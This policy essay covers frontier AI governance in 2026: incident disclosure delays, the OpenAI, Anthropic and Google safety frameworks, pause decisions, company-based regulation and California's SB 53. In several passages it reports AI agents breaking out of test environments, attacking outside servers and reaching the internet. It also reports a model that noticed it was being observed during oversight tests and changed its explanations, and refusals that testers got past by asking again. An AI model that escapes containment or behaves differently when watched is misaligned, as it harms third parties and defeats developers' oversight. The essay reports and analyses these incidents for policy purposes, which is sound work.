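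| OpenAI agents and Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia | From 12 May | By Wikimedia, date not published | Wikimedia found it itself | By 7 October, by Wikimedia | Willison |

Much of the delay came before anyone had noticed the problem. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. Both companies found these incidents in reviews they began after the Hugging Face breach. A legal deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would not have shortened this part of the delay, but a duty to monitor tests as they run might have.

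People at each organisation decided how soon to disclose the incidents after detecting them. Anthropic notified the affected organisations within four days of starting its review and the public within a week. AISI also took a week to publish. Google knew for about seven weeks and confirmed the breaches only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. These differences support the diagnosis that the problem is organisational, whatever caused the models' behaviour. Prompt disclosure also matters to victims, because neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusion.

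Google said it had not gone public because its model had done no damage, and it compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security flaws and report them. But companies that offer bounties invite people to look, and these three companies had not. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI did not report the wiki activity because it had treated misalignment largely as a research question, to be covered in research publications.

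There can be good reasons to delay a public announcement. Services Australia needed time to close the security hole before other attackers heard of it, and its security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. These reasons don't justify a delay in telling the victim, who can't begin repairs without knowing about the problem.

A prompt disclosure can also be incomplete. On 9 October Anthropic described further activity by its agents without naming the websites involved. The *New York Times*, which Willison quotes, learned from two sources that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website.

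In September OpenAI set itself a timetable for publicly reporting incidents. According to a summary in an Australian official's email, the timetable allows six business days for incidents "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. The summary gives no limit for incidents that take longer to investigate. Australia is considering a mandatory reporting regime for AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the October hearing they would welcome one.

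## Companies' own safety rules and release decisions

OpenAI's timetable for reporting incidents is one of many rules that frontier developers have written for themselves. The most important are in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. If these frameworks reliably stopped developers from training or releasing dangerous models, there would be less need for a law to do it.

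### How a safety framework works

The developer sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. It tests its models against that threshold and promises specific safeguards for any model that crosses it. It also names the people who decide whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists another common feature, a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

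OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for hacking if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

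OpenAI's own rules require it to have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development too, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified them. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only OpenAI, which wrote its duties and can change them, and breaking it carries no outside penalty. OpenAI has a separate document for its duties under Californian and European law, and says the framework includes practices that go beyond those duties.

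The effect of a company's safety rules depends heavily on how the company interprets them. In April 2025, OpenAI described the danger that a model might bypass its sandboxes or monitoring. OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment" of any model rated High in hacking. OpenAI had treated some of its models as High since February 2026, so it arguably needed these safeguards for the July tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. It could reply that a test is not a deployment, and the framework gives no outsider the authority to settle the question.

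The tests also leave room for judgement. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming hard and took more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. Whether the stricter duties applied therefore depended on a subjective judgement, although Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

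### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out what Anthropic would do if a model needed better safeguards than the company had. It would first try temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or, where the danger was theft, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need the strongest of these steps only rarely.

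Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this system on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Anthropic pauses training, and withdraws the model or deletes its weights if temporary measures fail | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals |
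| Security for models that greatly speed up AI research | At least enough to stop theft by state-level attackers | Comparable security is a recommendation for the whole industry; Anthropic promises ambitious security research |
| Reports on risk | Summaries when Anthropic releases a model | A report every three to six months on all released models and some internal ones |
| Outside review | A roughly annual check that Anthropic followed its own procedures | The same check, plus expert review of some risk reports |

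Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can already make such a case, and it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies if even one close competitor cannot make that case. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

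*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, confirms that Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, but stresses that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. The change affects how Anthropic will handle more dangerous models in the future.

People disagree about how much Anthropic had originally promised. The person who led the revision writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The essay concedes that readers could easily take the old policy as a promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay objects that the old text read as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change.

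Version 2.2 partly supports both. Its main text is unconditional, but in a footnote Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed, or was about to cross, a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. The commenter's argument is still stronger, because uncertainty about rivals no longer obliges Anthropic to pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic would pause unless it had reason to think a rival was being reckless. Now it promises to delay only if it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that all its rivals are careful.

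Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. Version 3.1, of April 2026, clarifies that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks it should, but this does not oblige it to pause. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, request external reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has a separate appendix for the commitments that depend on competitors.

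### The developers' reasons

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is competition. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and each could spend three months on better safeguards before release. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other and the public is safer. If only one waits, it loses customers, and the public is still exposed to the other's model. Each developer does better commercially by releasing right away, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that both wait.

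Anthropic adds that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. When it published version 3.0, Anthropic said that this had not yet happened, but it gave up the pledge because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

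The second reason is that fixed rules written in advance can turn out to be bad. The person who led the revision thought that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. In a small example from 2024, Anthropic's policy called for tests every three months. Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late and that the extra time had produced better tests. It then extended the interval to six months. The change was probably sensible, but Anthropic was relaxing a deadline it had itself missed.

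### OpenAI's clause on rivals, and Google's revisions

OpenAI prepared for the same problem earlier and more cautiously. It announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

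OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's version 3.0 because it applies only after a rival has actually released a model, and OpenAI must announce that it is using the clause. But OpenAI itself decides whether each condition is met. The condition about overall risk may also be easy to meet, since a rival's unprotected model will already have raised that risk.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of a second change, which made tests of a model's ability to spread disinformation optional. OpenAI moved persuasion risks from the framework to other policies, including limits on using its tools in political campaigns. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because it is too vague about how much assurance OpenAI needs before proceeding.

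Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of the critical capability levels in its Frontier Safety Framework to identify the threats that need the strictest controls. In April 2026 it added thresholds called tracked capability levels in certain areas. A sharper definition can exempt some models that a looser one would have covered, but Google says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

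ARI claims that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the last two years. It gives no examples and does not name the developers, who are presumably Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The documents clearly support the claim for Anthropic and partly support it for OpenAI, which removed persuasion from its framework and gave itself a way to relax the rest. Neither of Google's two revisions is an obvious retreat, so the claim about Google needs other evidence. ARI also says that no external standard prevented these changes, which fits every change described here, since each company revised its policy on its own authority.

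### Decisions to hold back

Developers have also shown restraint that their frameworks did not clearly require. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only a limited release. Anthropic's policy leaves such decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The thresholds in version 3.0 of the policy cover biological and chemical weapons, sabotage and automated research, but not hacking. If Anthropic limited the release because of the model's hacking ability, the policy did not require that limit or prevent Anthropic from widening access later.

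The policy gave no outsider the power to overrule Anthropic's decision to release or withhold a model, but the federal government had that power in practice. In June, according to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6.

**The August pause.** In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it slowed down because of the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in hacking. It immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until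 28 August.

The pause delayed OpenAI's work and led to changes that require more computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. When the system raises a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the on-call staff who let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June would have had to justify their decision within 30 minutes, if the system had given the alert the highest priority.

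It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development at the Critical level. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Eleven days later, many of Astra's training runs and tests were still on hold, but others were continuing under stricter controls. OpenAI had promised to halt only until it had specified suitable safeguards, and by then it had defined new security requirements and started to implement them. It may have complied, but the wording of the promise let it decide for itself when the specification was complete.

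On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert assessment, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of the computer running it.

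OpenAI released the model two days later, as it announced in *Safety overview* (2026). It initially limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI admitted that the limits would also block some legitimate security work.

OpenAI's evidence that the safeguards were sufficient came largely from its own tests. In one set of requests meant to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also placed tempting targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its assigned work. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

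The second result is encouraging, but Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that when OpenAI tested whether Astra could evade oversight, the model began to detect that it was under observation and changed its explanations to suit the study. A model that can detect a test may behave better during it than elsewhere. OpenAI also claimed that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. That claim is little evidence of how safe its internal tests are, because OpenAI deliberately ran the July tests without those safeguards.

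Outsiders could check parts of this. External testers attacked Astra's defences, and the maintainers of the affected software could confirm the flaws OpenAI reported to them. But the framework left the release decision to OpenAI's leadership, and nobody outside the company could veto it.

On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model in training exploited a misconfigured part of the network and gained limited access to the internet. The August improvements had left this gap in the isolation they were meant to provide. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It had been less cautious in July, when it resumed hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server.

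OpenAI had planned to release **GPT-6.1 Astra** to the public in October. In September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named it as an example of a model that the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This is probably the strongest evidence of restraint among these cases, because the reported concern was the model's behaviour and OpenAI gave up a planned product. However, the tests, the standard and the decision were all internal, and OpenAI could also reverse the decision internally.

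OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. It has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that an activity is acceptably safe. It says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but it is unclear which ones must be. On 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, were beginning to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. These assessments began too late to check any of the decisions described above.

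### How much competition can excuse

OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against the strongest form of the competitive argument. It slowed down alone and still released its most capable model about six weeks after it disclosed the breach. Leading companies therefore seem able to absorb short delays, but perhaps not longer ones. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that the best models with published weights were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If that estimate is right, a company that waited half a year for better safeguards could lose its whole lead over those models.

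Anthropic's argument also works better for some dangers than for others. If a rival already sells a model that helps amateurs make weapons, one company's decision to wait does little to protect the public. But if a company's own agents may break out of a test environment and attack a hospital or a software registry, better isolation prevents that attack whatever its rivals do. Most of the 2026 incidents were of the second kind. Anthropic's argument requires that competition make the harm unavoidable, but a developer that hurried to run those tests, perhaps because of competition, could still have avoided it.

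Some critics question the motives behind calls for a joint slowdown. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that American developers have real safety concerns but also "some commercial anxiety", because Chinese models with published weights are undercutting them on price. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". An agreement among the leading developers could protect their market position as well as the public.

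These objections are weaker against rules that a public authority sets for all frontier developers. Anthropic writes in version 3.0 that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether the developers' arguments were adequate. Companies covered by such rules would lose less to one another by waiting. The rules would do less about foreign competitors they didn't cover, and a government that feared losing to one could be tempted to relax its rules, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's own rules allow those companies to do.

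## The proposal to regulate developers as entities

A public rule for all frontier developers has to define which companies it covers. In their July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to identify these companies by how much they spend on AI research, and to regulate their risky activities as a whole. The proposal covers only the most advanced general-purpose systems, not narrow software such as programs that process insurance claims. It allows some model-based and use-based rules to continue alongside it.

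Ball (2025) had made part of the argument alone three months earlier, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Ball observed that developers adjust their models' weights almost weekly and that future models may keep learning while people use them. A law about "the model" would then lack a fixed target, but the company would still exist.

Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Ball advised the White House on AI after writing the paper and has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports. The proposal would regulate his current employer.

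### The case against compute thresholds

SB 1047 did not become law, but Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois all use its threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that no research finding identifies 10^26 as a point at which models become especially dangerous. Most supporters of SB 1047 defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

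Figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, show how rough a guide to capability training compute has become. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into one capability score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 and took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 and took about 5 × 10^26. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 and took about 5.8 × 10^24, roughly one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's total. Epoch calls its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4, when developers may have known how to train more efficiently. Even so, the three scores are too close to rank with confidence, yet a threshold of 10^26 operations would probably cover only Grok 4.

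The threshold will also cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. Maldonado cites Epoch's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Legislators also have to define training compute. When the first thresholds appeared, pretraining was thought to use about 99% of the total, so the rest hardly mattered. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20%. Their paper lists several questions that legislators would have to settle. One is whether computing spent on a failed training technique counts. Another is whether all the computing used to run a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after release. A third arises when a developer uses a covered model to find a more efficient design, then trains a second model on that design with far less computing. The second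 model may be more dangerous than the first and still fall below the threshold.

States could answer these questions differently, so one state's law might cover a model that its neighbour's did not. To catch developers that counted in their own favour, regulators would have to audit training records, which would take time for both regulators and developers without making any model safer.

Maldonado accepts much of this criticism but still wants the law to target models. She proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. She aims to keep the category small so that developers of harmless models do not have to pay for audits and reports.

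Ball and Ramakrishnan object to triggers of this kind because researchers do not agree on which properties are dangerous or how to measure them. These properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. The trigger would also discourage developers from testing for them. Suppose a developer suspects that its new model can deceive the people testing it. If a positive result would bring years of inspections and skipping the test would have no consequences, the developer is better off commercially if it skips the test.

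Maldonado's proposal could avoid part of this problem if CAISI ran the tests itself. But CAISI would first need a simpler filter to decide whose models to test, such as training compute or spending, which a developer can estimate before training begins. Capability tests could still help determine how strict the duties should be for a developer already covered.

### Risks outside the model

Some dangers would remain even if regulators could measure every model perfectly. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that guards a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds powerful models of its own. A developer could also fail to vet an employee who later sabotages its safety systems, or secretly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such sabotage. A rule about how the developer handles its models would cover none of these failures.

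Other dangers come from combining AI systems. In one of their examples, a developer has a very capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such information. Testing either one alone would understate the risk of using them together.

The Hugging Face breach supports this part of the argument. The package server's route to the internet and the decision to restart the tests were part of OpenAI's operations, so a rule about the properties of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have covered either.

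However, this argument is about duties, and a law with a compute trigger could impose the same duties on the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for a spending trigger therefore depends mainly on the weaknesses of compute as a measure.

### The case against use-based rules

Their example of a use-based law is Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI, except small businesses, to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to jobs, banking, healthcare or other services. Bills with the same basic framework have been proposed in at least a dozen states.

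The bill defined a decision so broadly that it included minor choices made on the way to the final one. An employer advertising a job on social media, for instance, might have needed an impact assessment because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a small business, which by their own account the bill would have exempted, but the example would apply to a larger employer. They also worry that such paperwork would leave decisions about AI to senior managers, when new technologies usually spread through experiments by many people across an organisation.

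HB 1709 shows how far a use-based law can reach, but legislators could write a narrower one. Maldonado defends use-based rules as a separate layer of law for discrimination, surveillance and data misuse, because those harms depend on how people use a system. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept that some use-based rules may be justified.

The proposal's better argument against relying on use-based rules for frontier risks is that these rules may apply too late and to the wrong people. A model may become deceptive during training, and its customers can do little to detect or correct that. No customer was involved in the Hugging Face breach.

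### Banks, drugs and downloaded models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier developers resemble banks more than drug companies, because a model in use can become dangerous at any time. Someone may find a new way around its safeguards, or an attacker may have planted text in its training data that makes it malfunction months later. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses use the model, many systems could fail at once. The developer therefore has to monitor the model after release, and a regulator has a reason for ongoing oversight of the developer.

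The comparison works well for models that run on the developer's own computers, but less well for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI points out that once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, update the safeguards on every copy or withdraw the model. A drug company whose pills are already in people's homes is in a similar position, except that it can at least announce a recall. For open-weight models, a check before release matters more than supervision afterwards, so drug regulation is of some use as a guide.

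### Who would be covered

Under the sample text, a covered frontier developer is anyone who "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on covered AI research, or plans to spend that much in the current year. Covered research means work on models that learn from large and varied data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of handling a wide range of tasks and reasoning at least as well as a typical human. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer this wording as an example, and legislators could change the amount or count only spending on computing.

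This definition replaces technical disputes with accounting ones. Someone would have to decide how much of a new data centre that also serves customers counts as research. A company that claimed to be building a narrow tool might argue that it could not have foreseen its general abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect these disputes to be easier, since legislators and regulators who are not AI experts can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. They also expect the trigger to need fewer updates, which seems right as long as frontier research stays expensive.

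Four hypothetical developers show how the choice of trigger changes whom the law covers. Alder is a large company with very large models. Birch spends heavily on many smaller models that reason at length and work together. Cedar is a start-up that put much of its money into one big training run. Dogwood builds on published research and gives away the weights of a model that is a few months behind Alder's.

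| Developer | Research spending per year | Largest training run (operations) | 10^26 trigger | $1 billion trigger | Hybrid: either test | Hybrid: both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $6 billion | 4 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Birch | $3 billion | 6 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Cedar | $400 million | 1.5 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
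| Dogwood | $150 million | 6 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The compute trigger doesn't cover Birch, which may be doing research as risky as Alder's. The spending trigger covers Birch but not Cedar. Exempting Cedar is sensible unless its model is at the frontier as well as large. A law that applies when a developer meets either test covers both Birch and Cedar, though it will cover more companies like Cedar as computing gets cheaper.

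A law that applies only to developers that meet both tests covers only Alder. California's SB 53 sets a similar condition for its strictest duties, but uses revenue instead of research spending. SB 53 would not cover Birch, however much revenue Birch had.

None of these triggers covers Dogwood. Toner and Fist reported other criteria from their workshops that legislators could combine with compute, including benchmark scores and the number of people who use a model. A benchmark criterion might cover Dogwood if its model scored nearly as well as Alder's. But Dogwood would have to run the test and report the result before it published the weights, so the law would need to require at least that much of developers well below the frontier.

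### What covered developers would have to do

Ball and Ramakrishnan set out a range of possible duties, and warn that they may disagree with each other about the details. The lightest is disclosure, which would require developers to tell the public or the government about their riskiest activities, including training, safety tests, important internal deployments and monitoring for insider threats. Developers would also report signs of dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan call some meaningful disclosure requirement prudent but do not endorse anything stricter.

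A stricter law could require developers to write plans for managing novel risks and to set up an internal structure to enforce them. For example, a developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or bring in independent auditors before an especially risky decision. The strictest version would regulate AI laboratories like nuclear power plants, with an operating licence for each site, continuous inspections, security clearances for staff and formal training for operators.

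A company trigger changes even simple disclosure rules. A model-based law typically requires a report when a developer releases a new model, so it has to define "new", which is difficult because developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their existing models. A company-based law can instead require regular reports on everything the developer is training, storing or running, plus a report on any major decision that could cause severe harm. Such a duty could have covered the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

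Disclosure alone would probably not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI could have described its tests accurately in a quarterly report and still run them with a leaky package server. A law that regulates developers as entities could impose stricter duties, such as isolating the tests, but it could equally require little more than filling in a form.

### Splitting the company

A developer might try to avoid the trigger by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that existing law has ways to handle this. Banking regulators check whether companies are under common control, and labour law can treat closely connected businesses as one employer. In some cases, courts can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. There are so few frontier developers that an attempt to split one up would be easy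 to notice.

This is a good answer for subsidiaries, although a real statute would need a rule for adding their spending together, which the sample text lacks. It is less complete for independent companies that work closely together. One company might pay for the data centres and another do the research without either controlling the other, and the law would then have to specify whose spending counts.

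### Dangerous models behind the frontier

Dogwood is a bigger problem for the proposal. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread until even models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They argue that company-based rules would still be necessary then, because the most advanced models would add risks such as more sophisticated deception. But they concede that these rules might not be enough and that they have no very good answer for the remaining models.

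If only a manageable number of smaller companies could build such models, a separate set of company-based rules might cover them. If many could, governments might consider restricting who may possess or use powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such restrictions would seriously threaten personal liberty and doubt that they would work without close international cooperation. They most clearly support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier AI.

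How urgent this is depends on how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. AISI, which tested only hacking ability, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

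Other evidence suggests a larger gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. It also warns that open models may look worse than they are when run through outside providers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November, reports that the gap for Chinese models could grow to nine months, because American export rules have made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips and American developers have made their models harder to copy.

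How a model compares with its rivals also depends on the task. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, far behind the leading American models at hacking. Kimi K3 was still the best open-weight model they had tested, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

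Together, these estimates put the gap at roughly three to nine months. Rules for frontier developers may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but they cannot prevent it permanently. AISI thinks defenders can use the delay to prepare. The safeguards on open-weight models are not much of an obstacle either. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. A long simulated attack with that model cost about $1.19 at its advertised price, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, which got further in the attack.

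A compute trigger would not close this gap either. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train, about one twenty-fourth of the American threshold. It and Kimi K2.5 fall below even the European Union's threshold of 10^25. A company trigger works better for open-weight models from large developers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10^24 operations, so a compute rule applied to each model would miss it, but a rule applied to the whole company would cover it.

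### Foreign developers and the case for guarding access

A foreign developer that only publishes files is harder to regulate than one that sells a service. Stout (2026) explains in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the United States could put such a developer on its Entity List, which restricts exports to it. But that would not stop an American from downloading the developer's free model. The government could try to ban the file under emergency economic powers, but the statute that grants those powers exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

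Stout mainly criticizes Ball's later claim that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier research. Stout thinks competition from free models is healthy and that defenders need cheap models they can run themselves. He wants developers to secure their laboratories and guard the interfaces customers use to access their models. A developer can see suspicious accounts, payments and patterns of questions long before a regulator could.

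His main example is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has said that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If distillation explains much of the progress of Chinese models, requiring American developers to guard access to their models could slow foreign developers that American law cannot reach directly. The size of its contribution is disputed, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it, according to Tom's Hardware.

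Stout expects developers to improve their security faster than legislators can act. OpenAI tightened its controls within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, but a model in training still got onto the internet in September. Stout is right that developers should do this work, which is also a reason to place a legal duty on them if they do it badly.

Ball does not seem to judge bills by their trigger alone. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, Ball opposed SB 1047 but supports SB 53, even though SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold. He worries that early rules are hard to undo and could cause the outcomes they are meant to prevent.

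## California's SB 53 and what it requires of developers

SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mostly requires developers to publish and follow a written plan for managing catastrophic risks. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, but SB 53 is much narrower.

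### Who the law covers

The Act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), classifies developers by training compute and revenue. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

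Legislators addressed some of the problems Ball and Ramakrishnan raised. The compute total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes after the first training run, and a company cannot get under the revenue limit by dividing its sales among subsidiaries. The Act does not specify whether failed experiments count. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

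Because of the revenue test, a well-funded laboratory with little revenue does not count as a large frontier developer, however large its models are. Such a laboratory still has some duties, but the clause on fines applies only to large frontier developers. The hypothetical start-up Cedar, with one big training run and modest revenue, would have to report a serious incident but apparently could not be fined under the Act for failing to do so.

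### What developers must do

Most of the duties depend on how the Act defines catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

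A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and its response to incidents. Another is the risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

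| Duty | Who must comply | When it applies | Fine of up to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Continuously | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Yes |
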